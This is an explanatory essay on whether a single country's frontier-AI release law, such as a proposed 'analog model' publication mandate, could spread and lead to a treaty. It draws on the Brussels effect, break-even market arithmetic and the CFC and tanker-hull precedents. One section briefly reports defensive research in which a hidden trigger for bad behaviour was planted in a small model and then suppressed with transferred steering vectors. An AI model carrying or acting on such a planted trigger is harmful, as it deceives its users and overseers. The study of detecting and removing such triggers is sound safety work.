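# Can one country's AI law start an international agreement? How many countries, and how much of world GDP, a treaty needs

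## What would it mean to start an AI agreement with one country's law?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and very few companies train them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought international governance could focus on five to ten companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a lower count of roughly five. These frontier developers sell their models across much of the world, but each has its headquarters and main computing sites in one or a few host countries, whose laws apply to it directly.

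Governments that want common rules for such companies can negotiate a treaty and then pass the national laws it calls for. Or one of them can pass a law first (a unilateral measure) and leave the treaty for later. Some people think starting with one law would take too long. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advises states against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue for now, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The case for starting with one law is that each stage could make the next one easier.

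### The argument in four steps

1. One large jurisdiction adopts a rule on how developers release AI models. (The European Union counts as one jurisdiction, since its regulations bind all its members at once.)
2. Developers comply, because the alternative is to leave their home or give up a market they want to keep.
3. Other governments copy the rule.
4. Governments sign a treaty that fixes what is already common practice.

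Step 2 is a claim about companies, while the other three are claims about governments and need different evidence. Judging whether developers will comply means comparing what the rule costs them with what they would lose by leaving. For governments, the question is what a second one gains by copying a law that the first has already passed.

That gain may be small. If a developer finds it simplest to apply one country's rule to everything it releases, the rule operates worldwide, and other governments benefit without acting. Good compliance could therefore make other countries less likely to copy the rule, which would be a problem for the argument that compliance leads to copying.

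Belfield gives some reasons to expect governments to move anyway. They will want to know that other states are not free-riding on their rules or undercutting them, and they won't want to fall behind best practice. Once several countries have rules, multinational developers will also have a reason to lobby for one standard, because they don't want to supply slightly different information in a dozen different ways.

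There are early signs of copying in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with international approaches. Both call for developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. The bills' core elements have also inspired a possible federal bill. This is convergence, but much of it is between states of one country, and a published document is about the easiest thing a legislature can require.

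The sequence has one practical advantage over a plan that begins with a treaty, which may bind nobody if too few states join. If the sequence stalls after step 2, a law is still in force and companies are still obeying it.

### Two kinds of release mandate

The rule in step 1 could take many forms, but the most important here are release mandates, which are laws that set what a developer must do when it releases an AI model. A **publication mandate** requires the developer to publish something, such as a safety framework or a small version of its model. A **release gate** forbids release until the developer meets a condition, such as passing a safety test.

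Under Belfield's plan for domestic regulation, companies begin by sharing the results of their own safety tests with the government. Later, independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes also run tests, for which they need access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Eventually, the regulator decides whether to authorise deployment. If the tests don't show that a model is acceptably safe and secure, the regulator can demand further tests, stronger safeguards around the deployed model, or more training on different data.

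The power to refuse a release makes this a gate, and some proposals that look like gates lack it. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework centred on mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, before a model is released. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a gate binds developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up.

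Existing US policy is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government up to thirty days of access to an unreleased model, and it disclaims any mandatory licence, so on paper it is not a release mandate. But the newsletter writer hightechir argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks officials had used the voluntary system to shape how two of the most powerful models were released.

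The two kinds of mandate differ in their effects abroad. Once a developer publishes something under a publication mandate, researchers in any country can download it, whatever their own governments have done. One host country's law is therefore enough to produce the full benefit for the models it covers. Other governments need their own laws only if the first law doesn't cover every developer.

A release gate gives other countries much less. It keeps an untested model off one market, and perhaps off all of them if the developer is based there, but it does nothing about a rival abroad who publishes a similar model. The regulated activity can move to places where the rule does not apply, which economists call leakage. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (July 2026) said that China's best models were only months behind America's and that most were open-weight, so anyone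 could run or modify them. It added that even if America managed to enforce a ban on those models, China's vast home market would keep their makers going. If that is right, the threat of losing a market, which step 2 relies on, has little force against a developer with a large enough market at home.

### The analog-model mandate

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at the company Martian, gives the most detailed example of a publication mandate. Its proposal would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog model" as well. The developer trains the analog on the same data and with the same objectives as the large model, then distils the large model into it by training it to imitate the large model's outputs. Outside researchers study the analog, and the developer applies what they find to the large model, which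 stays private.

Upadhyay and colleagues wrote the proposal with the failure of earlier rules in mind. In their account, critics defeated California's SB 1047 bill and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 by arguing that safety rules hold back innovation. A mandate that gives researchers something new to work with might avoid that objection.

The terms are fairly specific:

- **Size.** The analog has between 0.5 and 5 percent of the large model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The width of that range lets a developer keep the exact size of its large model secret.
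- **Timing.** Publication follows within one to three months of the large model's deployment. The developer must first check that the analog would not help people extract dangerous capabilities or break the large model's safeguards.
- **Contents.** The developer publishes the weights, a description of the model, a general account of the training data, and the training or distillation scripts or equivalent documentation.
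- **Licence.** An open licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT applies, with limited restrictions on misuse allowed.
- **Enforcement.** In the United States, regulators would use powers under the Export Control Reform Act. In Europe they would use the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. Penalties include fines, public notices of non-compliance and a temporary ban on further releases.
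- **Start.** The first year is voluntary, and the obligation begins in the second.

Under the temporary ban on releases, a developer that defies a publication mandate may lose the right to release its next model. The American enforcement route is odder, because officials would use export controls, which exist to stop technology from leaving the country, to make a company put technology where anyone in the world can download it. Upadhyay and colleagues don't explain how this would work legally.

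They do estimate the cost of compliance, using Amazon's list prices for computing and an analog with 8 billion parameters. Under the size rule, an analog of that size would correspond to a frontier model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the analog from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distilling the large model into it | 1,000 | $12,290 |
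| Safety fine-tuning | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting and downloads for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, or 0.2 percent if doubled to allow for staff.

The figure is probably too low. If the analog trains on the same data as the large model, its computing cost should scale with its size, so a model with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters should cost roughly 0.5 to 5 percent as much to train. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that the analog can share the main project's data preparation and training pipelines. Sharing them saves money but doesn't reduce GPU-hours, which account for nearly all the costs in the table. For a $100 million training run, the analog might cost $500,000 to $5 million.

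For step 2 the difference hardly matters, because no developer would leave the United States or Europe over five million dollars. If developers resist, it will more likely be because an analog could reveal information about their data and methods to competitors. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the table gives no dollar figure for it.

### Do findings from small models carry over to large ones?

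The mandate is worth copying only if safety work on the analog is useful for the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that it is, based mainly on two experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards refusing harmful requests.

Narmeen Oozeer, a co-author of the proposal, led the earlier of the two. Her team planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model of 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They then translated the vector for use in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 percent to under 5 percent.

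In the other experiment, Lee, Weber and colleagues (*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, 2025) took vectors for seven behaviours from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map between the small and large models' representations of 100,000 word fragments, used it to translate the vectors, and applied them to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, the translated vectors had effects similar to those of the large model's own vectors.

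Upadhyay and colleagues overstate this evidence. They write that the transferred vectors reproduce the full response curves of the native ones, but Lee and colleagues claim only similar trends in most cases. Lee and colleagues also found that models of one family "usually" share the same geometry, and that Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception. In the Qwen and Llama tests, the small model had at least about an eighth of the larger one's parameters, while the mandate caps the analog at a twentieth. The largest model anyone steered was also tiny by frontier standards.

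A later paper, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), fills part of this gap. It reports transferring three kinds of tool between 110 pairs of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One was a "refusal direction", a steering vector that makes a model refuse. When transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, it had 101 percent of the effect of the large model's own refusal direction. The small model is about 1.4 percent the size of the large one, well inside the mandate's range.

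The success depended on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map between the models. With ordinary questions, the carried refusal direction achieved on average 54 percent of the native effect. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised the average to 102 percent. With only school mathematics problems, it was 2 percent. So transfer works well when someone already knows which part of the model's behaviour a tool deals with and has included examples of it, which is hard to do for a danger nobody has thought of yet.

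Other results are weaker. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed in which a direction carried between model families changed behaviour about as much as a random direction did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a study by Agarwal of all 20 ordered pairs among five models. Carried directions succeeded 71.0 percent of the time, against 68.0 percent for the models' own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline, but the advantage was not statistically significant. Even the models' own directions barely beat the baseline, so the study is weak evidence either way.

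The work of Armstrong and colleagues bears directly on the mandate because carrying a tool from the analog to the large model requires access to the large model's internal activity, which developers do not give to ordinary users. Outsiders could therefore discover things on the analog, but only the developer, or an inspector with the same access, could apply them to the large model, and nothing in the proposal requires the developer to do so.

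Refusal directions also transferred as well between model families as within them, which may weaken the case for the mandate. If other tools transfer in the same way, researchers could do much of the same work on the open models that companies already publish voluntarily, and a specially distilled analog would add less than the proposal assumes. Its remaining advantage would be for studying problems specific to one developer's data and training, which researchers could not find in an unrelated model. These experiments did not test whether distillation preserves such problems in the small copy.

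Under the heading "Uncertainty and Potential Limits to Transferability", Upadhyay and colleagues themselves write that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale and never show up in an analog, and that research on transfer from weak to strong models is still young. They ask for continuing tests and regular reviews of the policy. These doubts are hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that interventions "reliably transfer", but they fit the current evidence better, which supports transfer of simple linear tools between open models up to about 70 billion parameters. It doesn't yet cover the largest private systems, or the more complicated tools that researchers use to trace how a model arrives at an answer.

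### What a treaty would add

The preprint names enforcement routes in the United States and the EU, which takes it only through steps 1 and 2 of a plan for an international agreement. It contains no treaty plan and no figure for how many countries, or how much of world GDP, a treaty would need. The nearest thing to an international element is a remark that the US standards agency NIST "or similar bodies internationally" could audit compliance.

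The abstract of *Position* published by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference is the same as the preprint's and mentions no treaty, number of countries or share of GDP. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered for its first position-paper track. It replaced written rebuttals with a survey of authors, so they did not have the usual chance to answer such a question during review. Steps 3 and 4 therefore extend the proposal in a way its authors have neither suggested nor rejected.

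Describing that extension requires a few terms from treaty law, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, illustrates most of them.

**Signature** is a government's formal expression of support for a treaty. It does not yet bind the state to the treaty's obligations. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998.

**Ratification** is the act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the treaty's limits never applied there.

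A treaty's **entry into force** is the moment it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after governments agreed on its text.

A **participation threshold** is the number or share of states that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

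**Coverage** is the share of a total that an agreement includes. Belfield notes that 178 of the 193 United Nations members belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is 92 percent coverage by number of states.

A treaty's coverage depends heavily on which total it is measured against. If every member of the atomic agency except the United States and China ratified an analog-model treaty, it would have 176 parties and cover 91 percent of the UN's membership. But it would lack the two countries whose developers The Economist was comparing when it described the race at the frontier.

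Three things therefore determine how far the four steps can go. The location of developers determines whom the first law reaches directly. A host country can bind a company that sells nothing there, and a few host countries might be enough for a publication mandate. The share of world GDP matters where a government has no developer to regulate and must rely on access to its market. GDP is a rough measure of what that access is worth to a company, and a poor one if the company can survive on sales in its home market. The number of countries matters most in steps 3 and 4, because states join treaties one at a time and a treaty's threshold may be a number of countries. It also matters more for a release gate than for a publication mandate, because an untested model can still be released in any country without a gate.

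## How can one country's rule reach companies and governments elsewhere?

A government can affect AI companies beyond its borders through the developers on its territory, the customers in its market, or the supplies that developers need, such as advanced chips. The United States can use all three, but most countries can bargain only over access to their customers.

### Three levers

A country can use ordinary law to **control developers at home**. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed for its stock-market listing. American authorities can therefore fine the company or order it to hold back a model, even if all the model's customers live abroad. China has the same power over its own developers.

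Such commands can have immediate effects overseas. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Foreign users lost access regardless of their own governments' views.

A developer could escape the rule by moving abroad, but this would be hard for a frontier company. By early 2026, Anthropic had long-term computing commitments of more than $417 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

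A country can reach companies based elsewhere by setting **conditions on market access**. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act can also apply when only a system's output reaches Europe. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score generated by a company in Lagos or Nairobi. Even companies outside the Act's scope may have to supply evidence of testing and data quality if a European customer or parent company asks for it.

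Companies can avoid these conditions by staying out of the market, or sometimes by rearranging their business. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes putting a human decision-maker between the AI system and the European user, so that the company can dispute whether an AI produced the output. Every country has some power to influence companies by setting conditions on market access, but that power is strong only where the customers are worth a lot.

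**Control of supplies** lets a state refuse to export something, or export it only to buyers who follow its rules. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. All four companies are American, but most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and companies in the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories use. Any one of these governments could disrupt the work of a developer that has no other supplier. Anthropic warned investors that future US chip controls could limit where it and its partners build data centres.

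Refusing to supply chips is a slow and rather blunt way to influence a developer. The developer keeps the chips it already has, so a refusal mainly affects later models. A refusal also gives the developer's government a reason to pay for its own chip supply chain.

### The Brussels effect

Most research on how rules spread concerns the market lever. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how EU standards become entrenched in other countries without the EU having to use international institutions or seek anyone's cooperation. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, gives five conditions for this and says that a jurisdiction needs all of them:

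- **Market size.** Global companies can't afford to give up its consumers.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions can write detailed rules and enforce them.
- **Strict rules.** It has the political will to demand more than other jurisdictions do.
- **Targets that cannot easily move.** Capital can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
- **Products that are costly to split by market.** Companies would rather follow one standard everywhere than make a different version for each set of rules.

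Bradford thinks the last condition explains the most. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal, because two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can be technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into a product's basic design, or economic, because one large production run is cheaper than two small ones. Some companies could split their products but prefer not to, since customers may resent getting the less protected version.

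The United States has long had the market and the institutions to spread its rules abroad. In Bradford's account, it lacked the will to regulate strictly from the early 1990s, although she saw signs of change by 2021. Strictness alone doesn't make companies follow a country's rules elsewhere, either. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, but Western companies have not adopted them worldwide.

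The condition about movable targets matters for how a legislature drafts a release mandate. Data centres are capital, and a company planning a new one can choose another country. But the company can't avoid the mandate by building elsewhere if the mandate covers every model it sells to residents, wherever the model was trained.

### Companies adopting a rule and governments copying it

Bradford distinguishes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside Europe though no law requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. The EU's data protection law of 2018, the GDPR, had both effects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans two of the GDPR's main rights, to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. By 2022, six countries,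 including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

Companies' compliance with an EU rule could lead governments elsewhere to copy it. A multinational that already pays to follow the rule has a reason to lobby for a local version, so that its local competitors bear the same expense. Copying is also easier for a government once the largest companies comply. But Siegmann and Anderljung write that researchers have demonstrated this route for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. It is more common for American and Californian rules. The step from compliance to copying is therefore a weak point in the plan to begin with one law, at least if that law is European.

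Siegmann and Anderljung describe three other routes. Governments may use a foreign law as a blueprint because they think it is well made. The EU may promote its rules in standards bodies and negotiations. It may also reward countries that copy its rules, for instance through trade requirements.

Critics say much of the copying is not fully voluntary. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a study that describes governments rushing to adopt privacy laws to keep market access and political favour. Such laws might still support a treaty later, but a government has less reason to enforce a law it passed to please a trading partner. Even voluntary copying can be superficial. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which had led to few court cases in Europe.

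If copying a rule brings benefits, a government could have a reason to pass it even when companies already follow it everywhere. Under an equivalence clause, for example, the first jurisdiction to pass the law would accept approvals from any country with a similar one, so a developer in such a country could get approval once, at home. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it implausible that the AI Act would spread this way because they expected it to offer few such benefits.

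Bradford's theory also implies that a treaty is more likely to follow a law that spreads partway than one that companies obey everywhere. She expects the EU to turn to cooperation where the Brussels effect fails to reach markets that matter to European exporters, because those exporters then compete against companies subject to looser rules. Where the effect does reach those markets, the EU has less need for an agreement.

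### The 2022 forecast for EU AI rules

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that only parts of it would spread.

| Part of the proposal | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Would governments copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely, where the requirements are new | Possibly |
| General-purpose models usable for high-risk tasks | Likely for some | Possibly |
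| Systems for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Possibly |
| Credit scoring, policing and other regional uses | Probably not | Possibly |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Likely for some | Unclear |
| Bans on particular uses | Mostly not | Unclear |

They were less confident about some of this than the table suggests. They expected only a "very weak" worldwide effect from the duty to tell people about AI, because a company can comply by adding a line of text for European users. They thought China was more likely to copy from the Act than the US federal government was, with American states somewhere in between.

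The prediction about bans matters most for release gates, because a gate works like a ban until the developer passes it. Siegmann and Anderljung reasoned that a company facing a ban would not offer the product in Europe but would keep selling it elsewhere. They allowed that a company might instead change its product to escape the ban and sell the changed version everywhere, or that a European ban might make the product disreputable abroad.

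Some of the forecast's assumptions have since come true. Its conclusion about general-purpose models depended partly on whether the final Act would cover them, and it does. Another assumption was that the EU would remain stricter than the United States. CSIS found in 2026 that the EU regime covered more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law. Illinois is stricter on one point, since it requires outside evaluations of frontier models and the text of the AI Act does not. This matters because companies can follow the toughest requirement on each subject, whichever jurisdiction it comes from. The forecast can't show whether developers have applied the European rules worldwide.

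### How large must the market be?

A company deciding whether to obey a foreign rule can compare its cost with the profit at stake. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue R and keeps a share m of it as profit. It earns a share g of its revenue in the regulating market, and compliance costs C per year. If it leaves that market, it loses m × g × R. It therefore complies when

m × g × R > C

and the break-even share of revenue is

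g = C / (m × R).

A developer with revenue of $50 billion and a margin of 40 percent makes $20 billion a year in profit. These figures and the costs below are illustrative.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Break-even share of revenue | Sales in that market |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.001% | $500,000 |
| $5 million | 0.025% | $12.5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| $5 billion | 25% | $12.5 billion |

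The top row is roughly twice Upadhyay and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an analog model, to allow for staff. At that cost, almost any market is large enough to make the developer stay, and one large corporate customer could be worth more to the developer than the cost of obeying. The same is mostly true at the higher estimate of up to $5 million. At $5 billion, very few jurisdictions have enough customers to make the developer stay.

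The EU is probably not one of them. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated its share of the world AI market in three ways. Spending data for Europe gave about 20 percent, the European Commission's comparison with software gave 22 percent, and the EU's share of world GDP gave at least 15 percent. Their conclusion also gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, without explaining the lower end. At 15 to 22 percent, the EU could impose a cost of $3 billion to $4.4 billion on the illustrative developer before it left the EU market.

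Additional countries help because each one that adopts the same rule puts more of the developer's revenue at stake, while much of the compliance cost stays the same. A market with 15 percent of revenue and another with 10 percent could together impose the $5 billion rule, which neither could do alone, if their rules were similar enough that the same compliance work satisfied both.

The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters, which leaves a little over a third for all other countries. If the illustrative developer had the same sales pattern, foreign governments would need to represent markets that supply about three-quarters of its foreign revenue to reach 25 percent of its total revenue.

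The margin is harder to measure. The relevant margin is the revenue a company would lose by leaving a market, minus the costs it would no longer have. Using the company's overall operating margin instead can give absurd results. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, so under the formula Anthropic would leave every market with any compliance cost. A fast-growing company will also count the profits it expects in later years, so a small market may have more influence than its current sales suggest.

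GDP is only a proxy for g, because countries differ in how much they spend on AI per dollar of output and in which developers they buy from. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, well below its share of Anthropic's sales. China's GDP gives it little leverage over American developers that don't sell there.

The number of users in a country would be a worse measure of its influence than GDP. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, came from outside the United States. But subscriptions brought in only $789 million of the company's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue that year, and most of the rest came from customers who paid by volume. Five of these customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a small country that was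 home to one of them could have more influence than its GDP or population would suggest.

### Can developers split AI products by market?

A company that stays in the regulating market still has to decide whether to apply the rule elsewhere, and Siegmann and Anderljung compare the costs of each choice. Applying it everywhere may mean extra compliance work for each new customer and some lost sales, if the compliant product is less attractive. Keeping two versions means paying to build and maintain both. The rule spreads when keeping two versions costs more than applying the rule everywhere.

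Whether a company follows one country's rule worldwide depends heavily on how early in development it would have to separate the compliant and non-compliant versions of its product, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork, since a developer that wanted a non-compliant version for other markets would have to train a second model. Late forks are cheap. Tesla, for example, reduced the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI company can likewise add a warning or switch off a feature for users with European internet addresses.

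When a model runs on the developer's own computers, access is the easiest thing for the developer to vary by country. The American directive on Mythos and Fable divided access by citizenship, which is a finer distinction than country.

A release gate therefore tends to spread only partly to other markets. The developer pays for a safety test once and can use the results everywhere, and if the test exposes a fault, the developer may well correct the model for all its customers. But it has no such reason to delay the release everywhere. Suppose the gate delays a release by three months and, at worst, stops all sales during that time. Waiting only in the regulating market costs the developer a quarter of its yearly profit there, which is better than leaving and losing all of it. Waiting everywhere would cost a quarter of its yearly worldwide profit, and the foreign law doesn't require it. So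 the developer stays in the regulating market and delays the release only there, unless its host country forbids the release everywhere.

This kind of separation isn't possible with published weights. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the most popular variant of Llama, Meta's open model family, was downloaded more than 7.7 million times from one site. Under the open licences they propose for analog models, anyone with a copy may pass it on, so blocking foreign downloads would achieve very little. Repealing the mandate later would not remove the copies people already have.

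The costs of publication are also worldwide, because competitors in every country can study the analog. If publication reduced the illustrative developer's worldwide profit by 2 percent, it would lose $400 million a year, and the break-even share would rise from 0.001 percent to about 2 percent. Many markets would then be too small to make compliance worthwhile. Upadhyay and colleagues say that Meta reported no measurable loss of commercial revenue from publishing Llama, but Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than a company that sells access to its models.

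A developer could also avoid part of the mandate by offering different models in different markets. If the duty applies only to models sold in the regulating market, the developer can offer an older model there, publish that model's analog and keep its newest system for customers elsewhere. Researchers everywhere would get a small copy of the older model, but not of the system that worries them most. A host country can close this gap by applying the duty to a release anywhere in the world.

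The threat of losing access to a foreign market puts little pressure on Chinese developers that already publish their weights and can rely on their home market. This weakens a rule that sets conditions for releasing a model more than one that requires publication, because these developers have already given up most of the secrecy that publication would take away.

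## When has one country's technology rule become an international one?

Governments were regulating other technologies on their own long before AI, and some of their rules became treaties. The United States acted early on aerosol gases, oil tankers and biological weapons, and the European Union on carbon emissions from foreign flights. An international agreement followed each time, but the aviation agreement was much weaker than the European rule, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons agreement.

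### CFCs in spray cans, 1978 to 1987

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, two chemists in California proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The US government banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). CFCs stayed legal in other products, and in sprays where they served as solvents or active ingredients.

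Sweden may have been the first country to ban CFCs in aerosols, but sources disagree on the date. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates the ban to January 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) gives June 1979 as the start of the Swedish phase-out, eight months after the American ban took effect. Canada was reducing CFC sprays through a voluntary programme, and the Netherlands required labels on them.

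American producers bore much of the cost of the US ban on CFC sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts their loss from the ban at 20 percent of the global market. Some of that loss would probably have come anyway, because Johnson Wax and other consumer brands had begun to abandon CFC sprays in 1975. European producers such as ICI kept selling CFCs for sprays because their governments rejected the American approach. The fall in American demand left US factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade.

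For about eight years, the American ban did little to change the minds of the main European producers. The ban also became harder to extend at home. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, but new scientific reports then lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, stopped funding research on substitutes. It had found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were still on sale.

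In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. A DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. The company also had a commercial reason to change its position, because it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, but only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. In September 1986, DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

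DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed company officials, give more weight to profit but think the treaty also needed the public alarm about the ozone hole. DuPont wanted assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage, and it preferred a weaker international rule to a stricter American one.

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. They also had to list products containing those chemicals and ban imports of them from non-parties, although a party could object to the list. A producer therefore couldn't avoid the cuts by moving to a country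 outside the treaty and exporting back, and staying out became expensive for any country that wanted to sell refrigerators or air conditioners to the parties.

The Montreal Protocol was signed nine and a half years after the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, but only one year after DuPont changed its position. The treaty capped the chemicals themselves, while the 1978 law had banned only one use of them. This mattered because by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosol use.

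In 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Two years later, governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries, which had argued that rich countries caused the problem. Demand for the two main CFCs fell faster than DuPont expected. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's substitute.

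### Double hulls for oil tankers, 1990 to 1992

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in response. The act required new tankers serving the United States to have a second hull inside the outer one, to make spills from collisions and groundings less likely. It also phased older single-hulled tankers out of the US trade, most of them by 2010. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), the review that Congress required, describes the law as a unilateral departure from earlier work through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

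The law mostly affected foreign ships, since foreign-owned or foreign-registered tankers carried more than 99 percent of the crude oil that reached the United States by sea. According to the National Research Council, a double hull added 9 to 17 percent to the price of a tanker and 5 to 13 percent to its running costs. Replacing the world fleet with double-hulled ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with single-hulled ones.

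Double hulls cost shipowners a large sum but added only about 10 cents to the price of a barrel of oil. That was about a tenth of the shipping cost, which was itself 5 to 10 percent of the delivered price, so double hulls raised the delivered price by 0.5 to 1 percent.

Tanker owners had a strong reason to follow the rule because the United States accounted for about 30 percent of the world's seaborne oil movements. An owner who ordered a new single-hulled tanker in 1991 could not use it to serve American ports. Other governments had less to lose by agreeing to a common rule once the biggest customer had changed what the industry would build.

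The United States also moved quickly to propose an international rule, sending one to the IMO in November 1990, three months after the Act passed. In March 1992, the IMO added two regulations to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. These required new tankers of 5,000 tons or more to have double hulls, with a gap of one to two metres between the hulls depending on the ship's size (IMO, 1992). Existing single-hulled tankers had to convert or retire after 25 or 30 years. The amendments would take effect in July 1993 unless objections came from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage.

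The IMO adopted the double-hull standard 19 months after the American law, and the standard took effect 16 months later. This was possible partly because governments were amending an existing treaty, MARPOL, under a procedure that counted silence as consent. AI has no equivalent treaty to amend.

The United States did not accept the MARPOL amendments. They allowed a "mid-deck" design and other alternatives that gave at least the same protection, and their retirement dates differed from the American ones. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) explains that the Act allowed only double hulls, so Congress would have had to change the law to accept any alternative. The government told the IMO in December 1992 that the new regulations would not bind the United States without its express approval. MarineLink reported that it took the same position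 on later amendments in 2002. A country that wants its law to lead to a treaty might do better to accept equivalent measures from the start.

The American law kept old ships out of American waters but could not stop owners from using them elsewhere, which is leakage. The MARPOL treaty made owners retire those ships from international trade altogether. After another spill, from the tanker *Erika* off France in 1999, IMO members brought the retirement dates forward twice, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*.

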